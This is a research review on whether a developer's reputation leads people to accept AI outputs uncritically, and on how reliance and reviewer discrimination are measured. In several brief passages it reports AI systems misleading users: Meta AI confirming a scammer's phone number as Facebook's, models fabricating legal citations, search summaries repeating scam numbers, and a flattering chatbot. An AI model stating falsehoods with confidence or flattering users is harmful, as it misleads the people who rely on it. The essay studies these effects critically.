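# Deference to AI outputs because of the developer's reputation, and how people learn to review them critically

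## What does it mean to defer to an AI, and how is it measured?

People who use an AI system have to decide whether to check each answer or simply accept it. Sometimes they accept an answer because of the developer's reputation, meaning what they believe about the developer's size, spending, expertise and record. Psychologists and computer scientists were studying how people take advice from machines long before chatbots existed, and philosophers have debated for even longer when it is reasonable to take an authority's word. Developer reputation is relevant to both questions, but few researchers have studied its effect directly.

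In May 2024 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported the case of Dave Gaudreau, a former provincial politician in Manitoba who wanted to telephone Facebook. He found a support number online but suspected a scam, so he asked Meta AI, the chatbot that Facebook's owner had put in its Messenger app, whether the number was a Facebook help line. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) reproduces the chatbot's reply that the number was genuine and that Meta listed it as a contact for Facebook, Instagram and more. But the number belonged to a scammer, who got Gaudreau to install an app. According to heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, Gaudreau reasoned that he had no cause for doubt because Meta itself had confirmed the number in its own app. The University of Manitoba's *Winnipeg man caught in scam* (2024) adds that the police opened an investigation and that he no longer trusts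 AI.

His reasoning was understandable because Meta does know its own telephone numbers, but he missed that a company's knowledge does not automatically reach the text its chatbot generates. The case is only one man's account of his own motives, and the company's name, the official-looking setting and the confident wording all made him more likely to trust the answer.

A language model can word a false statement as confidently as a true one because of how it writes. It repeatedly chooses a likely next piece of text, given the text so far, and it learned what is likely from a huge amount of human writing. A true sentence and a false one of the same form can both be likely. For example, a sentence confirming a telephone number has a standard form, and so does the number itself. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court documents containing AI fabrications, makes the same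 point about case law in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He says citations always follow one format, so a model can easily fill in the template with a case that never existed. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether a cited case exists is to look it up.

Giving the chatbot access to a search engine helps with some of this but creates another way for the same kind of error to occur. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) describes how fraudsters fill forums with fake numbers for well-known businesses, and Google's AI summaries then repeat them. Lily Ray, a search-marketing researcher quoted in the article, thinks many people accept these summaries because Google's results were reliable for decades. She offers no data, but a reputation earned by one product could plausibly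 carry over to another in this way.

### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) gives the common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another party. Trust and reliance often go together, but people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Somebody with a deadline in ten minutes may paste in an answer she doesn't trust. Survey responses about trust in a company are therefore weak evidence of whether people check its chatbot's answers. Irlenbusch, like many economists, also uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance.

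Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both trust and deference in the same people. They had 20 doctors work through 30 diagnoses each with a simulated AI assistant. For every case, the doctor gave a diagnosis, saw the assistant's recommendation, gave a final diagnosis and learned the right answer, then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust therefore predicted deference, but even when their trust was high, the doctors rejected roughly three in four wrong diagnoses. The trust levels also weren't assigned at random, so doctors who are easily persuaded may simply report more trust.

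Deference is narrower than reliance. It means accepting an output because of its source, without weighing the output itself. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two views of how users should treat AI outputs, and uses "deference" for both, although only the first fits the narrow sense used here. On that view, AI preemptionism, the output of a sufficiently reliable system should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. On the view he prefers, the output is one reason, possibly a very heavy one, that the user adds to what she already knows. A doctor who sees "melanoma" on the screen and stops thinking about the lesion has deferred in the narrow sense, but a doctor who gives the verdict a lot of weight and still notices that the image shows a tattoo has not.

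From the outside these two doctors can look identical, because on most days they both accept. That makes deference hard to observe. A researcher can get at it by holding the output fixed and changing the apparent source, so that any change in acceptance must come from the source; this is how one tests a developer's name, though such experiments are few and small. Or she can hold the source fixed and vary whether the output is right. Somebody who only defers will accept the wrong outputs as often as the right ones. (The reverse doesn't follow. A person may study every answer carefully and still be unable to tell.)

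People can also rely on an AI uncritically because it writes well, rather than because of who developed it, and this explanation has to be ruled out. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the phrase "cognitive deference" for this effect of language, in which human-sounding text seems to encourage users to rely on it directly without checking the facts.

### The four outcomes

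An output is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it. That gives four combinations.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, as Gaudreau did, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance requires both accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and a person can be good at one of these and very bad at the other.

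Automation bias is a tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for information oneself. Gaudreau, for example, had begun a search and let the chatbot finish it. Ibrahim and colleagues list automation bias among the mental habits that may explain overreliance, but it isn't itself a cell in the table. When the aid is wrong, people with this tendency fall in the overreliance cell. When it is right, they fall in the same cell as people who checked, and the two groups can't be told apart by outcome. A long run of good results is therefore weak evidence that anybody is reviewing the outputs.

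A single accuracy figure is misleading. If a system is right 90 times in 100, a user who accepts every output without reading it will also be right 90 times in 100.

### Weight of advice

The crudest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues object that agreement also counts the cases where the person thought so anyway. Researchers therefore often collect an answer before showing the advice. With yes-or-no questions they can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer. With numerical questions they can measure how far people move:

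weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager estimates that a project will take 200 days, an AI tool estimates 300, and the manager settles on 275. The weight of advice is (275 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200) = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way from her first estimate to the tool's. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 means she adopted the advice completely. If her first estimate had also been 300, the denominator would be zero and the measure would be undefined, which is reasonable because nobody could tell whether the advice influenced her.

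Weight of advice is useful for comparing sources. If two groups receive the same 300-day estimate under different company names, a difference in their average weight is an effect of the name. But the formula doesn't include the project's true duration, so it can't show whether people should have relied on the advice as much as they did. The manager's weight of 0.75 was far too high if the project takes 210 days, and too low if it takes 300.

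The measure also requires a first estimate. Gaudreau had a suspicion but no number of his own to compare with the chatbot's answer, and many people who consult a chatbot are in the same position. Requiring people to commit to an answer beforehand, as these experiments do, may make them more critical than they would be at home.

### Telling good answers from bad

For people whose job is to catch errors, the more useful measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for observers deciding whether a faint signal is present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI systems. In this model, every output raises some suspicion in a reviewer. Wrong outputs raise more on average, but some correct outputs raise more than some wrong ones. The reviewer flags an output when her suspicion passes a threshold.

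Reviewers can then differ in both discrimination and criterion. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart the wrong and right outputs lie on that scale of feeling, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is where a reviewer puts her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A reviewer with a low enough threshold will be suspicious of every output, even if she can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

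Both come from two observable rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that she flags. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of right outputs that she flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, sets out the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

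Now take a reviewer who sees 40 outputs, 10 of them wrong, before and after a training course. (To keep things simple, assume that the two sets are equally hard.)

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right outputs flagged | 3 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| z(H) | −0.25 | 0.52 |
| z(FA) | −1.28 | −0.52 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.03 | 1.05 |
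| Criterion, c | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Correct decisions in total | 31 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

After the course, the reviewer's overreliance has halved, from six errors accepted to three, but her underreliance has tripled, from three correct answers rejected to nine. If the organisers report only the first row, the course will look like a success. Her d′ has barely changed, which means she rejects more outputs but is hardly better at telling right ones from wrong ones. She now makes fewer correct decisions than the 30 she would get by accepting all 40 outputs unread. A course that taught her to recognise errors would have raised her hits without raising her false alarms. For instance, if she rejected seven of the 10 wrong answers and three of the 30 correct ones, her d′ would be about 1.81.

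The extra suspicion may still be worthwhile. She caught three more errors but raised six more false alarms, which is an overall improvement if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a needless check, as it probably does in a hospital. But more suspicion is different from better judgement, and anyone who evaluates training for reviewers needs both the rate of errors caught and the rate of false alarms to tell which one the training produced.

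With so few outputs, a single one can also change the result. If she had flagged five wrong outputs before the course instead of four, her starting d′ would have been 1.28, and the course would appear to have made her worse. Researchers commonly adjust small counts by adding 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this when measuring how well people spot AI teammates. With that adjustment, the reviewer's d′ is 0.98 both before and after the course, so the tiny improvement disappears.

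*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same theory to more than 41,000 real decisions from 10 datasets, in which dermatologists judged skin lesions and lay people judged news headlines and suspected deepfakes, among other tasks. When people disagreed with the AI, they took its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43, meaning that people could hardly tell good advice from bad, and a c of roughly 0.63, meaning that they mostly stuck with what they already thought. A positive c is a reluctance to accept advice here because a hit means accepting right advice, whereas for the reviewer above, whose hits were flags, it was a reluctance to flag.

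The typical failure in these data was underreliance, which counts against the idea that people simply accept whatever a machine produces. I don't think it settles much about developer reputation, though.

None of the 10 datasets compares one company's name with another's. The rates also cover only cases in which a person's own answer differed from the AI's, so they exclude people with no answer of their own, like Gaudreau. In four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues had to use a separate group who worked without AI to infer whether the answers differed.

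All of these measures are harder to apply to conversations with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the older experiments assume one piece of advice, one decision and a known right answer, whereas a chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs, some of them correct, and the user may accept the argument but reject the recommendation, or ask more questions before deciding. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final draft and tracking whether people click on sources. For questions of fact, they also propose controlled studies with seeded errors, which researchers insert deliberately so that they can count hits and false alarms statement by statement.

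## Does the developer's name change what people accept?

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025). Two groups of students received the same kind of feedback but read different accounts of who had built the system behind it. The students were recruited from computer science courses at an American university, and each did a practice job interview over a video call. A few days later, they logged in to a website to see what they were told was an AI system's assessment of their interviews. Trained researchers, not an AI, had scored the answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for signs of anxiety, such as filler words and long pauses, and had picked written advice from a prepared list.

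Before they saw any scores, the students rated six of their own answers on the same two scales. They then read a description of the supposed AI. One group read that a graduate student had built it as a decision tree, a simple kind of model, and trained it on 150 interview transcripts from the university. The other group read that Meta AI had built it as a deep neural network and trained it on 63 million news articles, then on more than 100 interview transcripts. The descriptions also labeled the model's complexity "Basic" or "Advanced" for anyone unfamiliar with the terms, and students had to pass a short quiz on the details before continuing. Finally, they rated 12 of their answers, including the original six, with the AI's scores shown beside them.

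The students who had read about Meta AI gave ratings closer to the scores on the screen, and they moved further towards those scores from their own first ratings. For each result, the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen student from the Meta AI group was more favourable to the system than a randomly chosen student from the other group, so 50% would mean no difference. The chances follow from the average ranks that Chu and colleagues report. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the descriptions had no effect.

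| Measure | Chance that the Meta AI student is more favourable | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Movement from first rating towards the AI's score | 76% | 0.004 |
| Closeness of own ratings to the AI's scores | 74% | 0.007 |
| Agreement with the written advice | 69% | 0.031 |
| Willingness to apply the advice | 68% | 0.044 |
| Willingness to use the system | 66% | 0.061 |
| Self-reported trust | 60% | 0.269 |

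Chu and colleagues measured trust with 12 questionnaire items and found no significant difference between the groups. They attribute this to the difference between trust and reliance. That may be right, but trust may also have risen a little, and the experiment was too small to tell. With 21 students in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.

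The small sample also weakens the positive results. Chu and colleagues made six comparisons, and if one tightens the threshold to allow for that, only the first two rows of the table remain significant. Small experiments that do reach significance also tend to overstate the size of an effect, because a modest estimate would have missed the threshold. (There is a slip in the reporting too. Chu and colleagues say they analysed 42 students, but the ranks they print for three of the measures, including trust, add up only if there were 43. One extra student is unlikely to matter much.)

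The movement score also differs slightly from the weight of advice in the previous section. Chu and colleagues used only the answers where a student's first rating was at least five points from the AI's score. They then seem to have averaged the size of the change over only the ratings that moved towards the AI's.

### What the two descriptions mixed together

The bigger problem is that the descriptions the two groups read differed in developer, algorithm, training data and complexity label, and any one of these could have produced the whole effect. Chu and colleagues tested descriptions of a graduate student's decision tree and Meta AI's neural network. To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the technology, they would also have needed to test a graduate student's neural network and Meta AI's decision tree.

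There is some evidence that people will defer to an algorithm just because it seems complex, even without a famous company behind it. The economist Mathieu Chevrier's profile page at Université Côte d'Azur summarises his work with Brice Corgnet, Eric Guerci and Julie Rosaz. They found that the more complex people thought an algorithm was, the more willing they were to follow its wrong advice.

People mention several of these cues when researchers ask them directly. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what non-experts want to know about an AI before they rely on it, one participant said "I just really depend on the company's reputation". Another treated the size of the database as the AI's experience and thought a larger one deserved more trust. These accounts may not match people's actual reasons, but they make it hard to assume that only the Meta name, and not the 63 million articles, influenced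 people.

The students may also have been sensible. Computer science students would expect a large neural network to read an interview better than a small decision tree, and usually they'd be right. But the graduate student's 150 transcripts may have been the larger set of actual interviews. Leaning towards the better-sounding model isn't by itself a mistake, though how much weight such a description deserves is a separate question.

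We also can't tell from this experiment whether the Meta description makes people accept errors. The scores came from trained coders who agreed with one another about 82% of the time, and Chu and colleagues are confident that all the students saw reasonably good output, so students who moved towards the scores were probably improving their ratings. In the previous section's terms, the Meta AI group could have shown appropriate reliance and the other group underreliance. The experiment also had no group without a description, so the Meta name might have raised acceptance, or the graduate student description might have lowered it.

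### Bets on ChatGPT's mathematics

Mathieu Chevrier also ran a laboratory experiment on a system that did get things wrong. In *Social Reputation as one of the Key Driver of AI Over-Reliance* (2025), participants bet on whether ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot that was much weaker at mathematics than its successors, could solve mathematical tasks. Chevrier told them explicitly that it only processed text, but they bet on it anyway and earned 67.2% less than participants who relied on another person's skills. The overconfidence persisted whether the tasks were easy or hard and however long people had spent using ChatGPT, and it was no smaller among those who had asked it mathematical or counting questions before.

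Chevrier attributes the overconfidence to "social reputation". The more participants thought other people trusted ChatGPT, the more they relied on it. If he is right, a system's reputation can outweigh a plain statement that it isn't built for the job.

The losses are easier to accept than the explanation for them. Chevrier's wording suggests that he measured how trusted each participant thought ChatGPT was, rather than varying it by, for example, telling half of them that most people distrust it. That belief could therefore correlate with reliance without causing it. Somebody who is impressed by ChatGPT will probably assume that others are too, in which case their own confidence leads to the perceived reputation. People also know that computers are good at arithmetic, and they could extend that trust to a chatbot without considering anybody's opinion of it.

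*From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block* (2024), also a laboratory experiment, suggests that people may follow bad mathematics simply because they can't see that it is bad. Participants got significantly lower mathematics scores with ChatGPT's help than without it, mainly because the weaker ones couldn't tell its invented answers from correct ones. But this doesn't fully account for Chevrier's result. His participants were betting on what ChatGPT could do, and an inability to spot wrong answers wouldn't explain why those who thought it was widely trusted relied on it more.

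Even in Chevrier's interpretation, the reputation is what other people think of the product. A participant could believe that everyone trusts ChatGPT without knowing anything about OpenAI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a product's popularity than about the effect of its developer's reputation.

### Which companies people say they trust

In June 2026, Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and weighted the answers to resemble the country's AI users. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% put it among their three most trusted platforms. The equivalent figures were 60% for Google's Gemini and 41% for Anthropic's Claude. Zou thinks the ChatGPT and Gemini figures plausibly reflect the brand recognition of OpenAI and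 Google, since these respondents had no recent experience of the products.

That is a reasonable reading, though the numbers are less striking than they look. Nearly everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, so the 54% comes from about 260 people and the 60% from about 370, and the gap between the two could easily be chance. Respondents recognized about six of the eight platforms on average, so someone who picked three of those six at random would include ChatGPT half the time. People presumably fill some of the three places with assistants they already use, which leaves less room for the others, so the 54% probably does partly reflect reputation. It doesn't mean that 54% of non-users trust ChatGPT, because someone who distrusts all of these companies can still rank them.

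People who have used a platform rank it higher than those who haven't. Claude's share rises from 41% among non-users to 76% among users, and ChatGPT's rises from 54% to 78%. Zou concludes that smaller platforms have to earn trust through use. But people who already trust a platform are more likely to start using it, and Zou acknowledges that a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

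The survey is hard to apply to deference, mainly because of what it means by "trust". Zou introduces trust as which provider people believe will handle their sensitive information responsibly, and much of the survey is about privacy. A user may let Google store her messages and still check everything Gemini tells her, or she may accept its answers about tax law while worrying about where her questions go. The survey does not measure whether anybody accepted an answer. Zou also works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in the field.

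In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) removed the names altogether. They described imaginary AI companies by five features, each of which could be good, middling or poor, giving 243 possible companies. Each participant judged 40 of them, and the researchers discarded the first 13 judgments as practice. Because they varied the features independently, they could estimate each one's effect on trust, which Chu and colleagues couldn't do.

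Transparency and benevolence had the largest effects. Transparency meant explaining the technology clearly, and benevolence meant thinking about its benefits to society and listening to customers. The quality of the training data and the range of situations the system could handle mattered less. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the technology would work well enough for them.

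If so, trust in an AI company rests largely on things that have little to do with whether its next answer is correct. This might help explain the weak result for trust in the interview experiment, because Meta's name could suggest technical skill without suggesting openness or goodwill. (That is a guess. Nobody in that experiment rated Meta on either.)

Prissé and colleagues also review earlier work on organisational reputation, the stable impression that people share of an organisation. In 2016 Hengstler, Enkel and Duelli examined nine cases from health care and transport and concluded that firms promote trust in AI by connecting the AI to its developer's reputation. In 2023 Frank and Otterbring used real companies and found that consumers who trusted a company more were more willing to adopt its AI services. Prissé and colleagues object that neither study shows how reputation produces trust.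 Adopting a service also differs from accepting its advice, since a customer who signs up for a bank's AI adviser may still read every recommendation carefully.

### Weak and null results

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found little sign that reputation matters to trust after accounting for other beliefs. They surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, about seven possible sources of trust in ChatGPT. Students who thought better of its reputation did trust it more, but the correlation was weak (0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and the second lowest of the seven. The correlation for perceived expertise was 0.55.

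Bouyzourn and Birch then put all seven into a single regression to estimate how much each one adds when the others stay fixed. The coefficient for reputation was close to zero (−0.01, p = 0.954). Perceived expertise and the students' view of ChatGPT's ethical risks were the strongest predictors.

The regression can't show that reputation has no effect, because it holds perceived expertise fixed. Suppose a student trusts ChatGPT because she thinks it is an expert system, and thinks so because of what she has heard about it. Her trust comes from its reputation, but the regression measures only what reputation adds apart from perceived expertise, which in her case is nothing. We would expect a zero result whether reputation was irrelevant or worked entirely through beliefs about competence. The weak correlation is the better evidence against a large effect, although it comes from one university,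 where most of the students used ChatGPT more than once a week and had plenty of experience to judge it by.

*Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than AI-sourced snippets* (2024) reports an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In it, 199 Americans answered three obscure general-knowledge questions, such as which country exports the most quartz, with help from an AI assistant. Half of them saw text written by ChatGPT, and the others saw a featured snippet, the short extract from a website that Google shows above its search results. For this reason, the experiment sometimes looks like a comparison of two brands. Participants gained five cents for a correct answer, lost five for a wrong one, and could decline to answer. The researchers made some of the recommendations wrong on purpose, putting the same false detail into both versions.

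The two groups didn't differ significantly in overall trust or in how often they followed the recommendation on any of the three questions. The researchers report one difference in how trust changed between the first two questions, but the statistics they give for it contradict each other. Participants saw the source described only as "an AI-assistant", so the null result applies to the wording of the answers, not to whether people prefer Google's name to OpenAI's.

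On these three questions, readers accepted fluent chatbot prose no more readily than an extract from a web page, though many people suspect that fluency alone wins acceptance. If a researcher showed the same answers with the names attached and found a difference, the name would be the likely cause.

Some pairs of systems are less evenly matched. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers rated posts edited by the small model Gemma3:4b as less trustworthy than posts edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6. That gap could come from the writing itself. So if people see real answers from two companies under their real names and prefer one, the preference may reflect the quality of the answers rather than the companies' names.

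Showing a source can also make readers more careful. In *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, an economist describes her own experiment, in which readers could pay for a fact-check of a text before deciding whether to rely on it. Readers who knew whether a person or ChatGPT had written the text became suspicious and bought the check, and they were equally unsure about both kinds of author. The labels named a type of author and not a company, so the result may not carry over to brands, but it suggests that a label doesn't always raise acceptance.

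### A test of the name alone

The CSIRO researchers propose keeping the answers fixed and varying the stated source. A good version would give everyone the same answers from the same invented or anonymous system, with the same layout and description of the technology, and change only the developer's name. One group would see a famous developer's name, another would see the name of a small developer they had never heard of, and a third would see no name. The third group is needed to tell whether the famous name raises acceptance or the unknown one lowers it.

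The researcher should include some deliberately wrong answers to test whether the developer's name makes people accept more errors. In the invented figures below, accepting a correct answer counts as a hit when calculating d′.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Famous name, people still examine the answer | 89% | 55% | 1.10 |
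| Famous name, people examine it less | 89% | 75% | 0.55 |

In the second row, people have become more willing to accept any answer, but they tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. They are treating the name as one more reason to believe the answer. Only the third row shows deference in the narrow sense. There, their discrimination between right and wrong answers has halved, as one would expect if the name had replaced some of their own checking.

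The famous name could still raise overall accuracy in both cases. If the system is right nine times in ten, people decide correctly 78% of the time in the first row, about 85% in the second and 83% in the third.

The researcher should ask some participants for their own answer before they see the AI's, to calculate the weight of advice, and let others go straight to the AI's answer as they would at home. Recording whether people open a source or pay for a fact-check would also be useful, because it measures checking directly. A questionnaire about trust should come at the end, but it can't replace these measures of behaviour. In the interview experiment, behaviour changed without a clear change in trust. By contrast, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people using a chatbot that flattered them, found that the stronger labels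 lowered trust slightly and had little effect on how far people followed the advice.

Such a study would need many more people than Chu and colleagues had. If 40% of people accept a particular wrong answer when no developer is named and 50% accept it when one is, a researcher needs nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person judges one answer. The study would need fewer people if each person judged several answers.

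Real company names are a complication because people may react to anything they have heard about the company. Prissé and colleagues mention Facebook's face recognition, which the company suspended after public criticism. Someone who remembers that may react to Meta's record on privacy as well as to its size or skill. To separate these effects, the researcher could add invented companies and vary their staff, spending and past accuracy one at a time. The same method works for country of origin. The researcher could describe an invented developer as American to one group and Chinese to another, and keep everything else the same.

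Using invented companies or false labels deceives the participants. With real companies, a researcher can avoid this by asking several companies' systems the same factual questions and keeping only those that all the systems answer with the same short answer, including some they all get wrong. Each answer can then be truthfully labelled with any of those companies' names.

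## Why would size, money and expertise make an answer seem truer?

An experiment could show that a famous developer's name makes people accept more answers but still not explain why. People might rely on the name to save the effort of checking. They might admire the company and judge its answers more favorably, take its spending as a sign of confidence in the product, or follow everyone else. The reason matters because extra time will probably help people who rely on the name to save effort check better, but it may not help people whose admiration affects what they see when they check.

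Researchers developed these explanations by studying human speakers, advertisements and teachers. They have since partly tested the explanations about expertise and admiration on AI systems, but the evidence for those about spending and following others still comes almost entirely from outside AI. Separate experiments measured how people were affected by merely believing that an AI was helping them.

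### Expertise as a shortcut

A reader who can't judge a claim can judge its source instead. A psychology textbook from Macmillan defines a credible source as one that is both expert and trustworthy.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, gave students articles on questions such as the sale of antihistamine drugs. Some students saw an article attributed to a source they trusted, and others saw the same article attributed to one they distrusted. Both groups learned about as much, but students who distrusted the source discounted its claims. A month later, that difference had largely disappeared. The students remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source, so they accepted claims they had first dismissed. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

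If the same thing happens with AI, a developer's name should matter most right after someone reads the answer. Weeks later, the reader might remember a wrong answer from an obscure chatbot, forget where it came from, and believe it. In an office, the source could be lost within the hour, because a colleague who pastes the answer into a report usually leaves out the chatbot's name. To test whether the effect of the name fades, a researcher would have to question the same people again some weeks after they saw the answers.

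In later experiments, expert sources sometimes persuaded people more, sometimes made no difference, and occasionally persuaded them less. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, suggested that people can change their minds either by thinking through the arguments or by going by cues such as who is speaking. Petty and Cacioppo developed this idea into the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments, and how likely people are to do it depends on whether they are willing and able.

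Their experiment had eight versions. Students considered an unwelcome proposal, a compulsory exam in their main subject before they could graduate. The arguments were either strong or weak, and they supposedly came from either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or a class at a local high school. The exam would start either the next year, when the students would have to take it, or ten years later. When the exam would affect them, the quality of the arguments made more difference than the source did. When it wouldn't, the source made more difference, as a textbook graph, Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, shows. (The Carnegie Commission is also richer and more famous than a high school class, so the experiment can't separate expertise from fame and money, just as Chu and colleagues couldn't separate Meta's name from its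 technology.)

Fame and likeability can also serve as cues. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using magazine advertisements that featured either sports stars or ordinary people. Chaiken (1980) found it with likeable and unlikeable speakers. In her first experiment, people who cared about the issue changed their opinions more when they heard six arguments than when they heard fewer, and the speaker's likeability made no difference to them. People who cared less responded to the speaker's likeability but not to the number of arguments.

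For AI, this means that a developer's name should matter most when the user has little at stake or can't judge the answer. None of the other explanations gives a reason to expect this. An accountant who asks a chatbot about her own taxes should look at its reasoning, whoever made the chatbot. Gaudreau, the man who asked Meta AI about a telephone number, also had a lot at stake, but nobody can tell whether a number is genuine by looking at it, so he relied on the company's name. Many chatbot answers are similarly hard for users to judge, since people tend to ask about things they don't know.

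In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a dissertation that pooled earlier results, Stiff identified limitations in the model and preferred one by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which people's capacity for attention increases as a task demands more of it. Under that model, a person who cares about a question could give more attention to both the arguments and the source, so the developer's name might keep its influence even over careful readers with a lot at stake.

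Existing experiments on persuasion by chatbots can't settle this question, because they rarely vary the source. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that participants in these experiments usually talk to an anonymous system. In their own study, the participants who resisted persuasion best were those who scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much somebody enjoys thinking hard. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this result, but the result doesn't show whether those people are also less influenced by a developer's name.

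In *AI Washing*, Leffrang and Mueller (2023) varied the label in two online experiments with money at stake. When they labelled human advisers as experts, participants followed the same advice more closely. Labelling algorithms differently changed how participants said they saw them, but not how closely they followed the advice. This is roughly the opposite of the interview experiment, in which the Meta AI description changed behaviour without clearly changing reported trust. The algorithm labels described a type of technology, such as "artificial intelligence" or "statistical model", so a company's name could still have a different effect.

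*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) also offers some evidence on trustworthiness, the other half of credibility. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants were told that it belonged to a bank with a stake in their choice. People who use credibility as a shortcut should discount advice from such a source. Perhaps the participants ignored the source altogether, or perhaps the bank's apparent expertise made up for its motives. The experiment can't rule out the second explanation because it presented the bank's name and its interest together.

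### Admiration that spreads

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with a college teacher, who spoke English with the same European accent in both. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students didn't realize that how much they liked him had affected these judgments, and some in the cold group even believed the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Psychologists use the term halo effect for the way a general impression of a person changes how people judge that person's separate traits.

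A halo differs from a shortcut because the students did pay attention to the accent. If a developer's name works the same way, a user could read every line of an answer and still judge it too kindly. A shortcut should therefore make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas a halo might only make them readier to accept every answer. Sensibly treating the name as evidence would have the same effect as a halo, so a researcher would need another way to identify one. She could ask people to rate qualities for which the name is no evidence, such as politeness. If the same answer seems more polite with a famous name attached, the likely cause is a halo.

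*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) came close to testing this. The researchers told each of about 310 people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them talk with it and judge it as a mental health companion. People who saw the chatbot as caring also rated it as more trustworthy and better at its job, so their belief about its kindness seems to have influenced how they judged its competence.

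That comparison, though, depends on what people came to believe as well as what the researchers told them. According to MIT News, 88% of the people who read the positive description believed it, but only 44% of those who read the negative one did. People who dismissed the negative description, which warned of manipulation, may already have liked AI.

The chatbot's replies also changed. Half the participants used GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who thought the AI was caring became more positive towards it, and that the AI then became more positive too. This feedback did not occur with ELIZA. Some GPT-3 users may therefore have given higher ratings because their conversations were actually better. The same problem would affect a test of developers' names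 on live chatbots, since a user who respects the company may write different messages and get different answers.

An impressive label can improve some judgments of a system and worsen others, whereas a simple halo effect would improve them all. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) describes earlier work in which people thought the same system was more complex and competent when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled, for example, "computer". In some settings, the "AI" label also made the system seem less fair and less trustworthy.

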